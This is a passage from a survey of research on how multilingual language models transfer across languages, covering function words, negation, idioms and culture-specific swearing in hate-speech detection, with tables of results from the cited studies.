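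Every word without a link is a function word, but the reasons differ. Russian and Japanese have no article to link to *the*. The Japanese particle *wa* marks the topic and *o* marks the object, which English usually shows by word order. Turkish expresses "I" and the definiteness of the apple through endings. The *-m* of *yedim* means "I", and the case ending *-yı* marks the apple as a particular one. In German, *habe* and *gegessen* together correspond to *ate*.

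Cao and colleagues found their word pairs by running an alignment program in both directions and keeping only the one-to-one links that both runs produced. This rule makes the links more reliable, but it removes *habe* and every other function word that lacks a partner. They also excluded particles as a class, such as the *to* in *to go*, from their results. Their score of 0.70 therefore applies only to function words that have a clear counterpart, and they do not report how many others the rule removed. The dictionaries of Liu and colleagues filter words in a similar way.

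Function words do worse when researchers count all of them. *Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Part-of-Speech Tagging with Monolingual Corpora Only* (2026) evaluates taggers built with the help of automatic word links for several target languages. The taggers label function words less accurately than content words, except for coordinating conjunctions such as *and*. The paper suggests that this is because the linking program matches function words less consistently. Of the four kinds of function word tested, determiners have the lowest accuracy, though Cao and colleagues found them the easiest function words to match. Both results could hold if determiners often have no counterpart in the other language but are easy to match when they do.

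Generative models face a further difficulty because they have to produce the right function word as well as understand it. A chatbot that writes French must choose between *le* and *la*, a distinction that a classifier can usually ignore. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese and traced which internal features led a model to its next word. In the middle layers, most features responded to several languages, but the pathways that produced determiners were largely specific to one language. This finding rests on a small number of example sentences.

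### What happens when grammar changes in translation

Parsing is a good test of whether such mismatches do harm, because it depends directly on grammar. In "Japanese company", for example, *Japanese* is an adjective that modifies *company*. The Arabic translation keeps this relation, but the Japanese translation does not.

Arviv and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation between Syntactic Divergence and Zero-Shot Performance*, trained an mBERT-based parser on English and tested it on about 1,000 sentences translated from English into six languages. Annotators had matched the content words in each sentence pair by hand, but not the function words, because they considered those matches unreliable. The table shows the percentage of grammatical links that the parser identified and labelled correctly. The figures in brackets are for parsers trained on the target language.

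| Type of link | Russian | French | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words, same relation in English | 83 (89) | 82 (89) | 48 (67) | 37 (95) | 37 (46) | 50 (76) |
| Content words, at least one without a counterpart | 59 (74) | 67 (81) | 28 (51) | 10 (91) | 23 (26) | 32 (61) |
| Content words, relation reversed in English | 29 (65) | 45 (71) | 13 (50) | 10 (89) | 12 (25) | 23 (48) |
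| At least one function word | 62 (83) | 72 (85) | 25 (57) | 13 (95) | 20 (38) | 58 (68) |

The English-trained parser does much better on relations that are preserved in translation. Some of the others are harder in themselves, since parsers trained on the target language also do worse on most of them. The score in brackets minus the zero-shot score roughly measures the loss from transfer itself. Averaged over the six languages, this loss is 21 points for relations that English shares and 36 for reversed ones. It is 29 points for links that involve a function word, about the same as for content words without a counterpart (28).

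Function words therefore reduce parsing accuracy, and they have a large effect on the overall score because they take part in 38% to 59% of all links. But the loss varies widely between languages. It is 82 points in Japanese and 10 in Arabic, where the relations shared with English lose more than that. The Japanese parser also loses 58 points on relations that are the same in both languages, so function words cannot be its only problem. Because the annotators did not link function words, the figures do not separate those that have an English counterpart from those that lack one.

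Some transfer errors come from the grammatical labels linguists use. English grammar distinguishes several ways of modifying a noun, which other languages divide up differently. Arviv and colleagues merged the labels for these modifiers and used the resulting parser to extract facts, such as where a person lives, from Korean and Russian sentences. The score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 20.8 to 26.1 in Korean and from 31.1 to 33.3 in Russian. Two other changes to the labels raised the Korean score but slightly lowered the Russian one.

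A broader comparison, covering 24 languages, suggests a smaller role for function words. In *Cross-Linguistic Syntactic Difference in Multilingual BERT*, Xu, Gui and colleagues (2022) represented each grammatical link as the difference between the mBERT vectors of its two words, then measured how far apart these differences were for each pair of languages. The greater the distance, the more accuracy a parser lost when transferred from one language to the other. Links to auxiliaries and case markers were closer between English and Spanish than between English and Japanese, but so were links between verbs and their objects, which are often content words. When the team predicted the distances from the languages' grammatical features, word order mattered most.

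### Keeping the function words in place

If function words provide a frame for the sentence, a model might handle displaced content words as long as the function words stay in place. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026), in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, tested this with mBERT and XLM-R in English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They hid one content word in each sentence and had the model predict it. In one version they shuffled only the content words, and in another they shuffled everything.

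XLM-R correctly predicted 30.3% of the hidden English words in normal sentences, 16.6% when only the content words were shuffled, and 0.6% when all the words were shuffled. Shuffling only the content words removed between 42% and 57% of the original accuracy across both models and all five languages.

Shuffling only the content words did less damage than the full shuffle, but it also moved just 16% of the English words, compared with 91%. The accuracy that remained may therefore reflect the smaller disturbance rather than the fixed function words. Feldman and colleagues did not test the effect of moving only the function words. Their experiment shows that intact function words cannot make up for displaced content words, but it doesn't measure how much function words contribute. Restoring a hidden word is also a different task from zero-shot transfer.

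### Replacing the function words

Altering function words gives more direct evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) created artificial relatives of seven languages to imitate dialects that a model has never seen. In some of them, they replaced function words with invented words that sounded similar, so that Indonesian *untuk* ("for, to") became *antuk*. They had a 7-billion-parameter model translate the altered text into English.

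The model often worked out the meaning from the content words, but sometimes it connected them wrongly. It translated one normal Indonesian sentence as "The couple may choose to make an adoption plan for their baby", but after the change it produced "The couple decided to adopt a baby". The second translation keeps the important nouns but has the couple taking in a child instead of giving one up.

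Such an error might not affect a classifier's label if the label depends only on the topic. Bafna and colleagues found that the average relative loss from each kind of change was similar for translation, inference and choosing the right ending for a story. But the loss for individual artificial languages varied much more on inference and story endings than on translation. They explain that the answer in those two tasks may depend on a few specific words, so it matters which words the change affects.

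In real dialects, function words can be easy to fix. In *DialUp!*, Bafna, Chang and colleagues (2025) translated dialects and smaller languages into English, first replacing some of the words in each sentence with their equivalents in a major relative, such as Hindi for Chhattisgarhi. The table shows the average change in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, for the languages that the translation model M2M-100 originally handled badly.

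| Language family | Original score | Function words replaced | Content words replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | 12.6 | +12.0 | +0.3 | +11.4 |
| Romance | 9.6 | +8.0 | +1.6 | +9.8 |
| French-based creoles | 5.9 | +3.7 | +2.5 | +5.6 |
| Turkic | 5.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 | +3.0 |
| Arabic | 20.2 | +0.8 | −2.2 | −1.4 |
| Austronesian | 10.8 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

Replacing function words nearly doubled the score for the Indic languages, while replacing content words barely changed it. The benefit was smaller with Aya-23, a general language model, averaging 1.3 points. For languages that a model already handled well, such as French and Spanish, the replacements often made translation worse.

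These gains do not prove that function words carry more of the meaning. Function words are few but occur constantly, so a short list covers most of their occurrences, while the dictionaries available for small languages contain only a fraction of the content words. Most of these dictionaries listed very few function words, so Bafna and colleagues had to add more from parallel sentences. The method also depends on the languages being closely related. Chhattisgarhi and Hindi have similar sentence structures, so a Hindi function word usually fits in the same place as its Chhattisgarhi equivalent. This substitution would not work between Japanese and English.

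### Negation

A function word like *not* reverses the meaning of a sentence, so a model that misses it will get many inference questions wrong. Every language has an equivalent, though not always as a separate word.

In *Analyzing the Effects of Reasoning Types on Cross-Lingual Transfer Performance*, Karthikeyan K, Sathe and colleagues (2021) trained mBERT and XLM-R on English and measured how much accuracy each lost on inference questions machine-translated from English into nine languages. Earlier researchers had sorted the questions by the kind of reasoning they require. XLM-R lost an average of 8.1 points on questions that involve negation, its smallest loss in any category, and 12.7 points on questions that depend on sentence structure. mBERT lost 18.4 points on negation, more than in most other categories, so the relatively small loss on negation seems to require a model trained on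 more text.

Swahili was the exception. Negation transferred badly into it, and K and colleagues suggest its grammar may be the reason. Most of the other languages have a separate word for "not", which a model can learn to match with the English one. Swahili builds negation into the verb, so there is no separate word to match. "I am singing" is *ninaimba* and "I am not singing" is *siimbi*. The prefix *ni-* ("I") gives way to *si-* ("I ... not"), the tense marker *-na-* disappears and the final vowel changes.

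This explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it, because Swahili also has less training text than most of the other languages, which could produce the same result. Many of the translations were also poor. A native speaker judged 37% of a sample of the Swahili question pairs wholly unreliable and another 40% partly unreliable. But the pattern reappeared on a smaller, professionally translated set of questions, so translation errors are unlikely to be the whole cause. A good score on negation may also overstate what the model understands, because a classifier can predict that two sentences contradict each other from the presence of a negative word, without identifying what that word applies to.

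More recent evidence comes from inside generative models. In October 2026, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, published experiments on six open models of 1 to 12 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in negation, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". Let *h*⁻ be a model's internal vector for the negative sentence and *h*⁺ its vector for the positive one, both taken at the same layer. The average difference over 150 pairs gives a direction for negation:

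*d* = average of (*h*⁻ − *h*⁺)

While the model translated a new sentence, they added a multiple of this direction to its internal vectors for that sentence:

*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α should add negation to the translation and a negative α should remove it. A translation counted as a success only if its meaning was reversed, the rest of its content stayed the same and it was in the right language.

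The direction found from English sentences also worked in other languages. Across the six models and four languages (English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese), it added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%. Random directions almost never had either effect. Three of the models also translated from Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which were not used to find the direction. In these translations, the direction added negation in more than 85% of cases and removed it in at least 88%.

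The models translated 44 of the negative Chinese sentences without an explicit negative, for example with "unwilling" instead of "do not want". Subtracting the direction reversed the meaning of 30 of these, so that "unwilling" became "want". The direction therefore seems to represent, at least in part, the meaning of negation and not just the word *not*.

The directions taken from different languages are similar but not identical, with cosines between 0.48 and 0.82. This is enough for them to work across languages because, as the formula for *w*·δ shows, the effect depends on the part of a vector that lies along the relevant direction. Even at a cosine of 0.48, almost half the length of one language's direction lies along the other's.

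The experiments do not settle the question about Swahili, because Nguyen and colleagues tested only languages with a separate word for "not" and left negation inside words for future work. In Chinese, however, the English direction still controlled negation even though the models' vocabularies sometimes join the negator and the following verb into a single token. If models can handle such joining in a language with plenty of text, the shortage of Swahili text may be as much of a problem as the grammar.

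## Do models carry idioms across languages?

Models transfer the ability to recognise idioms better than the ability to interpret them. A model trained on English examples can often tell whether an Italian writer is using an expression literally or figuratively, even if the expression is new to it. It is much harder for the model to work out what the expression means or which English idiom matches it.

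### Why the meanings of the words do not add up

The ordinary meanings of *kick* and *bucket* do not help a model interpret the figurative meaning of *kick the bucket*. The phrase can also be literal, and *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) gives the example "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over". A model therefore has to learn the figurative meaning as a unit and use context to determine which meaning applies. Training text offers few chances to learn the figurative meaning, because an idiom is much rarer than the words it contains.

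Idioms also correspond unevenly between languages. Torunoğlu-Selamet, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel Cross-Lingual Benchmark for Multimodal Idiomaticity Understanding*, had 89 native or highly fluent speakers find equivalents of English idioms in 34 languages and varieties. The resulting dataset is called XMPIE. These are some of its entries:

| English idiom | Equivalent | How it corresponds |
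|---|---|---|
| bad apple | Turkish *çürük elma* ("rotten apple") | Nearly the same words |
| apples and oranges | Norwegian *epler og pærer* ("apples and pears") | One word differs |
| bad apple | Ukrainian *parshyva vivtsia* ("lousy sheep") | A different image |
| chocolate teapot | Brazilian Portuguese *bacia sem fundo* ("basin without a bottom") | A different image |
| cheat sheet | Greek *skonaki* | A single word |
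| bear market | Turkish *düşen piyasa* ("declining market") | A plain description |

Word-for-word translation works well only in the first case. To see how common such overlap is, the team translated the equivalents back into English word by word and linked any two that shared a content word. For the average idiom, the largest linked group contained a little over half of the equivalents. Most of the languages studied are European, so the overlap may be smaller worldwide.

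XNLI, as a translation from English, reveals little about the idioms of other languages, so researchers test them directly.

### Telling figurative from literal use

For *MultiCoPIE*, Sentsova, Ciminari and colleagues (2025) collected 7,880 passages containing 379 Catalan, Italian and Russian idioms. Native speakers marked each use as figurative or literal. The team fine-tuned XLM-R on about 26,000 English examples and tested it on the three other languages. For comparison, they trained a separate XLM-R classifier for each of the three on 1,600 to 2,000 examples in that language. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

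| | Catalan | Italian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "figurative" | 81 | 84 | 60 |
| Trained on the test language | 83 | 83 | 89 |
| Trained on English, all idioms | 91 | 87 | 87 |
| Trained on English, idioms with an English twin in the training data | 95 | 95 | 89 |
| Trained on English, all other idioms | 90 | 86 | 87 |

The top row matters because most of the Catalan and Italian examples are figurative. In Italian, the English-trained model is only 3 points better than a program that always gives the same answer. It found 70% of the literal uses, but only 59% of the uses it labelled literal were literal. The Russian examples are more balanced, and there the model beats the constant answer by 27 points. Russian is therefore the best evidence of transfer, even though it is the only language where training on local examples worked slightly better than training on English.

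The comparison with locally trained models is less informative. Those models had less than a tenth as much training data, and Sentsova and colleagues seem to have tested them only on a held-out set of about 20 idioms per language. The Catalan results had a standard deviation of 9 points between runs, which is more than the 8-point advantage of English training.

An English twin is an English idiom with similar words and the same meaning as one in another language, such as *break the ice* for Italian *rompere il ghiaccio*. Since XLM-R gives matching words similar vectors, a model that has learned the English idiom may recognise the Italian one as almost the same phrase. Twins raised accuracy by 5 points in Catalan, 9 in Italian and 2 in Russian, so they inflate the average. Most of the accuracy remains without them, although in Italian, accuracy on the remaining idioms is only 2 points above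 what always giving the same answer would score on the full set.

In English, the classifier scored 93% when most of the test idioms also appeared in the training data and 86% when none did. Its scores in other languages are close to 86%. Unfamiliar idioms are therefore harder even within English, and changing the language seems to add little difficulty, though the mix of literal and figurative uses differs between the test sets.

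A model may be able to do this task without knowing what the idiom means. Beans are out of place in a sentence about a meeting, so "I spilled the beans during the meeting" is probably figurative. A model could detect this kind of mismatch in any language whose ordinary words it represents well. Sentsova and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that adding the neighbouring sentences made little difference, so the model's clues are mostly in the sentence itself.

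### Finding idioms in running text

Transfer is weaker when models have to find the idiom themselves. In *Not Just a Piece of Cake*, Hefetz, Golan Hashiloni and colleagues (2025) had models label every word as the start of a figurative idiom, the continuation of one, or neither. They scored the models from 0 to 100 using macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight, however rare it is. A model that never marks an idiom scores about 33, because it does almost perfectly on "neither" and gets zero on the other two labels.

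| Test language | mBERT trained on English | mBERT trained on the test language | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), no fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 75 | 82 |
| German | 56 | 76 | 72 |
| Italian | 62 | 69 | 65 |
| Spanish | 59 | 38 | 65 |
| Japanese | 35 | 83 | 42 |
| Turkish | 33 | not tested | 46 |

Training on English transferred partly to the other European languages but hardly at all to Japanese and Turkish. A different set of English examples raised the scores in both to about 42, so the choice of training data also matters.

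Two results in the table are misleading. The Japanese training and test data contain the same 146 idioms, so the Japanese-trained model had seen every test idiom, and the 48-point gap exaggerates the failure of transfer. On the Spanish test set, English training looks better than Spanish training, but only 24% of the test idioms occur in the Spanish training data, and an unusually high 85% of the test examples are literal.

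Without any idiom labels, Llama, a generative model, did better than the English-trained mBERT in every language. Fine-tuning Llama on idioms in one language barely helped in others, where the largest reported gain was about one point. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version on English idioms lowered its German score from 78 to 67.

Hefetz and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to separate figurative from literal uses of idioms, using a smaller Llama model's internal vectors, averaged over the words of each idiom. A classifier trained on English scored about 70 in Italian and Turkish, close to the scores of about 75 for classifiers trained on those languages. Transfer did not work in every direction, as a classifier trained on Turkish scored below 10 in Italian.

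The team then converted the intermediate vectors into the words that the model would predict from them. Literal uses of *at the crossroads* produced words such as "intersection" and "junction", while figurative uses produced words such as "critical" and "risk". So for at least some English idioms, the model represents some of the figurative meaning rather than only detecting that the words are out of place.

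### Finding an idiom with the same meaning

Choosing an idiom's equivalent in another language requires knowing what both idioms mean. *G-IdiomAlign* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this, using single-sense idioms from Wiktionary, a collaborative online dictionary. Each idiom has a *gloss*, a short definition in English. The team used a separate model to turn the glosses into vectors, paired idioms whose glosses were each other's nearest neighbours, and discarded the weaker matches. This produced 18,785 pairs in nine languages, such as Spanish *ir al grano* and English *cut to the chase*.

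In the multiple-choice version, each question has one correct idiom and three wrong answers of different types. For example, these are the options for the Chinese idiom *shā rén bù zhǎ yǎn*:

- "fish-blooded", the correct answer;
- "kill without blinking an eye", a literal translation;
- "bat an eyelash", a real idiom that shares part of the literal image;
- "have a heart of gold", a real idiom with the opposite meaning.

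The table shows how often models chose each type of answer, in per cent. "Other" covers some target languages besides English and Chinese, such as German and Polish. DeepSeek and Qwen wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Target language | Correct | Literal translation | Shared word | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | English | 65.0 | 24.8 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
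| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Other | 62.9 | 28.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | English | 65.4 | 24.5 | 7.1 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Other | 54.1 | 37.8 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | English | 53.3 | 27.8 | 13.9 | 5.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Other | 43.4 | 46.4 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 39.1 | 41.5 | 14.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other | 31.4 | 52.5 | 12.8 | 3.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score, 65.2%. Literal translations made up 71% of its errors when the target language was English, 55% when it was Chinese and 77% when it was one of the other languages. With Chinese as the target, it more often chose idioms that merely shared a word. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the literal translation more often than the correct idiom in the other languages. All these models date from 2025, so the scores do not show what the strongest current models can do.

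Reasoning before answering raised DeepSeek's overall accuracy from 53.7% to 63.0%. It also helped Qwen, even though Qwen became more literal when English was the target. Its literal choices there rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, while its choices of idioms with a shared word fell from 24.8% to 14.8%.

The "other" languages all have a great deal of digital text, although Ye and colleagues describe them as lower-resource. The test therefore provides little evidence about languages that lack such text. The same method yielded only 1,014 pairs for Arabic, Korean, Thai and Vietnamese, and the team left these pairs out of the main evaluation.

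### How reliable is the answer key?

Some errors in this test are not real misunderstandings, because the idiom marked correct is often only a rough match. For each language pair except Chinese–English, three language models judged a sample of 50 idiom pairs. On average, they rated 68.5% as fully equivalent and another 23.8% as partly equivalent. Human judges rated 65.5% of 200 Chinese–English pairs as fully equivalent. Some closely related language pairs reached 96%, while German–Japanese and French–Japanese scored lower. Two of the three model judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, were also among the models tested.

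A perfect model could still score above 68.5%, since a partial match can be the best of four options. But roughly 8% of the sampled pairs did not match at all, and a question based on such a pair may have no good answer. The wrong options have faults too. When the team checked 200 questions by hand, only 163 had options that were all of the intended type.

The Chinese example shows how this can make models look more literal than they are. "Kill without blinking an eye" is not a standard English idiom, but it conveys ruthlessness at least as clearly as "fish-blooded" does. A model that picks it is wrong by the rules of the test but may still have understood the Chinese. The size of the literal bias is therefore uncertain, but a faulty key is unlikely to explain all of it, because the bias dominates in every model in the table.

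Tests with pictures show a similar bias, with a similar complication. Torunoğlu-Selamet and colleagues used five images for each idiom in XMPIE, including one of the figurative meaning and one of the literal meaning. They had EVA-CLIP-18B, a model that compares text with images, rank the five by how well they fitted the idiom. The table shows how often each image ranked first, as a percentage, where random guessing would give 20%.

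| Language | Figurative image first | Literal image first |
|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 90 |
| Brazilian Portuguese | 10 | 58 |
| Chinese | 14 | 32 |
| Turkish | 14 | 23 |
| Ecuadorian Spanish | 38 | 23 |

The model saw only the idiom, without a surrounding sentence, so choosing the literal image was not strictly wrong. The literal preference was weaker in Chinese and Turkish, but the figurative image still came first less often than chance, so poorer knowledge of the ordinary words is a more likely reason than better understanding of the idioms. Only in Spanish did the model choose the figurative image more often than the literal one, and the paper does not explain why.

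### How translation models process idioms

Earlier systems built only for translation had the same bias. Dankers and colleagues tested models that translate from English into Dutch, German, Swedish, Danish, French, Italian and Spanish on about 37,000 English sentences containing possible idioms. They counted a translation as word for word if it contained the literal equivalent of one of the idiom's key words, usually a noun, and as a paraphrase otherwise.

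The models translated 76% to 82% of the figurative idioms word for word, depending on the language, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal uses. The figures for figurative idioms are not error rates, because a word-for-word translation can be correct, as *rompere il ghiaccio* is in Italian for *break the ice*. The team also did not check whether the paraphrases were correct.

They then compared the models' attention in the two cases. Attention lets a model's vector for one word draw on the vectors of others. When a model paraphrased a figurative idiom, the idiom's words drew more on each other and less on the rest of the sentence than when it translated a literal use word for word. This is surprising because the context should help decide which reading is right. While producing the paraphrase, the model also drew less on the idiom's noun and more on the end-of-sentence marker, which carries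 little information. Dankers and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats the idiom as a unit and retrieves its translation largely from memory.

To test whether the models' internal vectors cause the paraphrases, they removed some of the information in them. They trained a linear classifier to predict from an idiom's vectors whether the model would paraphrase it or translate it word for word. If *h* is one of these vectors and *w* is the classifier's list of weights, the following step removes the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

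*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*) *w*

Now *w*·*h*′ = 0, so the classifier can no longer use *h*′ to tell the two cases apart. Other directions may still carry the same information, so the team repeated the procedure with 50 classifiers and then had the model translate the sentence again.

On average, 27% to 40% of the paraphrases of an idiom became literal. The Dutch translation of "we don't see eye to eye" changed from a phrase meaning "we don't agree with each other" to *we zien geen oog tegen oog* ("we see no eye against eye"). In a Danish translation about absent management, "across the board" became *på tværs af bestyrelsen* ("across the board of directors").

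But a control experiment, which instead removed information about how common the idiom's words are, had almost the same effect, with 27% to 34% of the paraphrases becoming literal. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the models have a distinct internal signal for idioms. It is better evidence that their idiomatic translations are easily disrupted, and that the models then translate the words literally.

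### What English glosses add

If a model translates literally because it does not know what the idiom means, giving it the meaning should help. Ye and colleagues tested this by having models produce an equivalent idiom themselves, with and without the English gloss. They examined 189 usable answers from Qwen3-8B in each condition by hand:

| Answer | Without the gloss | With the gloss |
|---|---|---|
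| Suitable idiom | 53 | 123 |
| Right meaning, but not an idiom | 40 | 30 |
| Literal translation | 60 | 6 |
| Other wrong meaning | 36 | 30 |

The gloss more than doubled the number of suitable idioms and almost eliminated literal translation. Qwen could evidently produce many suitable idioms in the target language that it failed to produce from the source idiom alone. Its main obstacle is therefore understanding the original rather than expressing its meaning in the other language. Even with the gloss, 30 answers still had the wrong meaning.

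The larger models also improved with glosses, but it is hard to tell by how much. Their scores come from an automatic measure that accepts an answer only if its vector is close enough to that of a single reference idiom. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 19.7% to 27.1% with a strict threshold. These figures are probably far too low. In a sample of 86 answers, people judged 35 correct, and the measure accepted only 7 of those, even with a slightly looser threshold.

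The experiment does not show that English is a good pivot for idioms. Ye and colleagues tested only English glosses, so the benefit may come from having the meaning stated at all. The glosses also had an advantage over ordinary English translations, because a person had already worked out the meaning and written it down. A system that has to translate the source idiom into English itself could translate it literally and pass on the error. English glosses also determined which idioms the benchmark paired.

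*CLIX* (Gluck, von der Wense and Pacheco, 2025) comes closer to testing English as an intermediate step. In this study, language models explained English idioms in Spanish and German, either directly or by writing an explanation in English and then translating it. The scores measure similarity to a reference explanation on a scale up to 100, averaged over the two languages.

| Model and idiom collection | Direct explanation | Through English |
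|---|---|---|
| GPT, smaller collection | 65.1 | 69.6 |
| GPT, Oxford dictionary | 61.0 | 66.1 |
| Llama, smaller collection | 59.4 | 60.2 |
| Llama, Oxford dictionary | 55.3 | 55.0 |

Explaining in English first raised GPT's scores by about 5 points but made almost no difference to Llama's. The test may favour this method, because the reference explanations were also written in English first, then machine-translated and corrected by native speakers. Five worked examples in the prompt helped GPT even more, raising the score of its direct explanations from 65.1 to 71.2 on the smaller collection. Because all the idioms were English, the results do not show whether explaining in English first would help a model explain a Chinese idiom to a Spanish speaker.

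Ye and colleagues acknowledge that English glosses of idioms may lose tone and culture-specific meaning. *Kick the bucket* and its German counterpart *den Löffel abgeben* are too flippant for a letter of condolence, but a translator who had only the correct gloss "to die" would not know that.

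## Why do models misread words whose force belongs to one culture?

A phrase can keep its literal meaning in translation but lose its *force*, what a speaker does by using it, such as insulting someone or complaining. An Italian whose washing machine has broken may swear with a phrase made of two insults to women, without insulting anyone. Each word has an English equivalent, so this is not a lexical gap. A model can learn what the words mean from English training examples, but not that Italians use the phrase this way.

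Much of the evidence comes from hate-speech detection, where the right label depends directly on force.

### Swearing mistaken for hatred

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, fine-tuned mBERT to detect hateful tweets in English, Italian and Spanish. Some datasets concerned women and others immigrants, but all used the same definition of hate. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random guessing would score about 0.5 if the classes were equally common.

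| Training language | Women, Italian test | Women, Spanish test | Immigrants, Italian test | Immigrants, Spanish test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.449 | 0.546 | 0.590 | 0.633 |
| Spanish | 0.337 | 0.839 | 0.683 | 0.630 |
| Italian | 0.808 | 0.463 | 0.777 | 0.666 |

A model trained on English detects hate speech against immigrants in the Spanish test as well as one trained on Spanish. For hate speech against women, the English-trained model scores 0.36 lower in Italian and 0.29 lower in Spanish than a model trained on the language of the test. Training on Spanish gives the worst result of all in Italian, even though the two languages are closely related.

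Nozza traced many of the errors to swearing. Spanish *puta* is an insult to women, but people also use it to express surprise. The Italian phrases *porca puttana* and *porca troia* combine "pig" with words for "slut", but they are general exclamations. The tweet about the washing machine means "how the hell can you break the washing machine". Nozza used an algorithm to estimate how much each phrase contributes to a model's decision. *Porca puttana* pushed a model trained on English and Spanish towards "hateful" and an Italian-trained model towards "harmless".

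The Italian test set has 294 tweets containing these phrases. The model trained on English and Spanish labelled 9 of them correctly (3%), while the Italian-trained model labelled 291 correctly (99%). This difference alone accounts for 28 points of accuracy on the 1,000-tweet test. On Spanish tweets containing *puta*, models scored 58% without Spanish training and 82% with it.

The problem would be less common in ordinary use. The organisers found many of the tweets by searching for keywords, which helps explain why the phrases appear in 29% of the Italian test tweets and *puta* in 78% of the Spanish ones. The Italian-trained model could also reach 99% without understanding the phrases. Annotators had marked all 276 tweets with *porca puttana* as harmless, so the model only had to learn that the phrase signals a harmless tweet.

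### How much of the loss do the phrases explain?

Nozza tested this explanation by removing the phrases from the data. The English-to-Italian score rose from 0.449 to 0.662 and the Spanish-to-Italian score from 0.337 to 0.627, but the Italian-to-Spanish score rose only from 0.463 to 0.479. The phrases therefore explain much of the failure in transfer to Italian, but little of the failure in transfer from Italian to Spanish.

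Adding 1% of the Italian training data, about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised the Italian score from 0.440 to 0.660, averaged over ten random samples. If the phrases are as common in the training tweets as in the test tweets, about seven of the 25 would contain one. The same step raised the Spanish score from 0.603 to 0.702. Adding local tweets is a less specific check than removing the phrases, because a model can also learn other things about the data from a few tweets.

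Finally, Nozza repeated the experiment with XLM-R. English-to-Italian transfer improved to 0.604, still well below the 0.806 from Italian training.

The contrast between women and immigrants was less clear than it first seemed. Montariol, Riabi and Seddah (2022), in *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training*, noticed that the collections differed in size and that the English tweets about immigrants differed greatly between the training and test sets. They cut every collection to 2,591 tweets, split each again at random and averaged five runs. They also tested XLM-T, which is XLM-R trained further on 200 million tweets in more than 30 languages. The table gives macro-F1 after training on English, with the score after training on the test language in brackets.

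| Model | Women, Italian test | Women, Spanish test | Immigrants, Italian test | Immigrants, Spanish test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 0.43 (0.88) | 0.42 (0.77) | 0.64 (0.76) | 0.49 (0.81) |
| XLM-R | 0.50 (0.89) | 0.52 (0.78) | 0.70 (0.79) | 0.52 (0.83) |
| XLM-T | 0.61 (0.90) | 0.62 (0.80) | 0.74 (0.78) | 0.49 (0.84) |

Transfer to Italian is still much worse for hate against women than for hate against immigrants, while transfer to Spanish now fails for both. Swear words about women probably don't explain the failure on hate against immigrants, so something else must also separate the English and Spanish data. It could be a cultural difference or a difference in what the collectors searched for.

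XLM-T scored 0.11 higher than XLM-R on Italian hate speech against women, with no additional hate-speech labels. It may have learned how Italians use the phrases from its training on tweets, or it may only have adapted to the style of Twitter.

### Why closer vectors are not enough

Representation alignment cannot solve this problem on its own because a classifier must give two sentences with the same vector the same label, as in the earlier example of "pass the salt". If an Italian sentence with *puttana* as an exclamation had the same vector as an English sentence with the literal insult, an English-trained classifier would label both hateful. Matching *puttana* with its dictionary translation would make this error more likely.

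Matching by use could help with these phrases. If the vector of *porca puttana* were close to that of "bloody hell", an English-trained classifier could label the tweet correctly. To place it there, the model needs Italian text that shows how people use the phrase, or translations that preserve its force.

Even this would not help when communities apply the label differently to the same text. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, showed how often this happens within one language. People in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States labelled the same 1,580 English posts. Five people from each country judged each post, and the majority decided that country's label.

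All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts. For example, a racist joke about Harlem counted as hateful in every country except South Africa. Agreement between two countries ranged from 74.0%, for Singapore and South Africa, to 83.7%, for Australia and Britain, and averaged 78.8%. A classifier that reproduced one country's labels perfectly would therefore match another country's labels only about 79% of the time on average.

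Any two groups of five people will disagree about some posts, even if they share a culture. To allow for this, Lee and colleagues formed random groups from the 25 people who judged each post. Pairs of countries agreed less than pairs of random groups, by 2.58 standard deviations on average. Countries with more distant cultural norms, according to an existing index, also tended to agree less (a correlation of −0.66 over the ten pairs). Nationality therefore matters, although the researchers found that most disagreements arose from different readings of sarcasm and from annotators' personal views on divisive topics.

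### What helps

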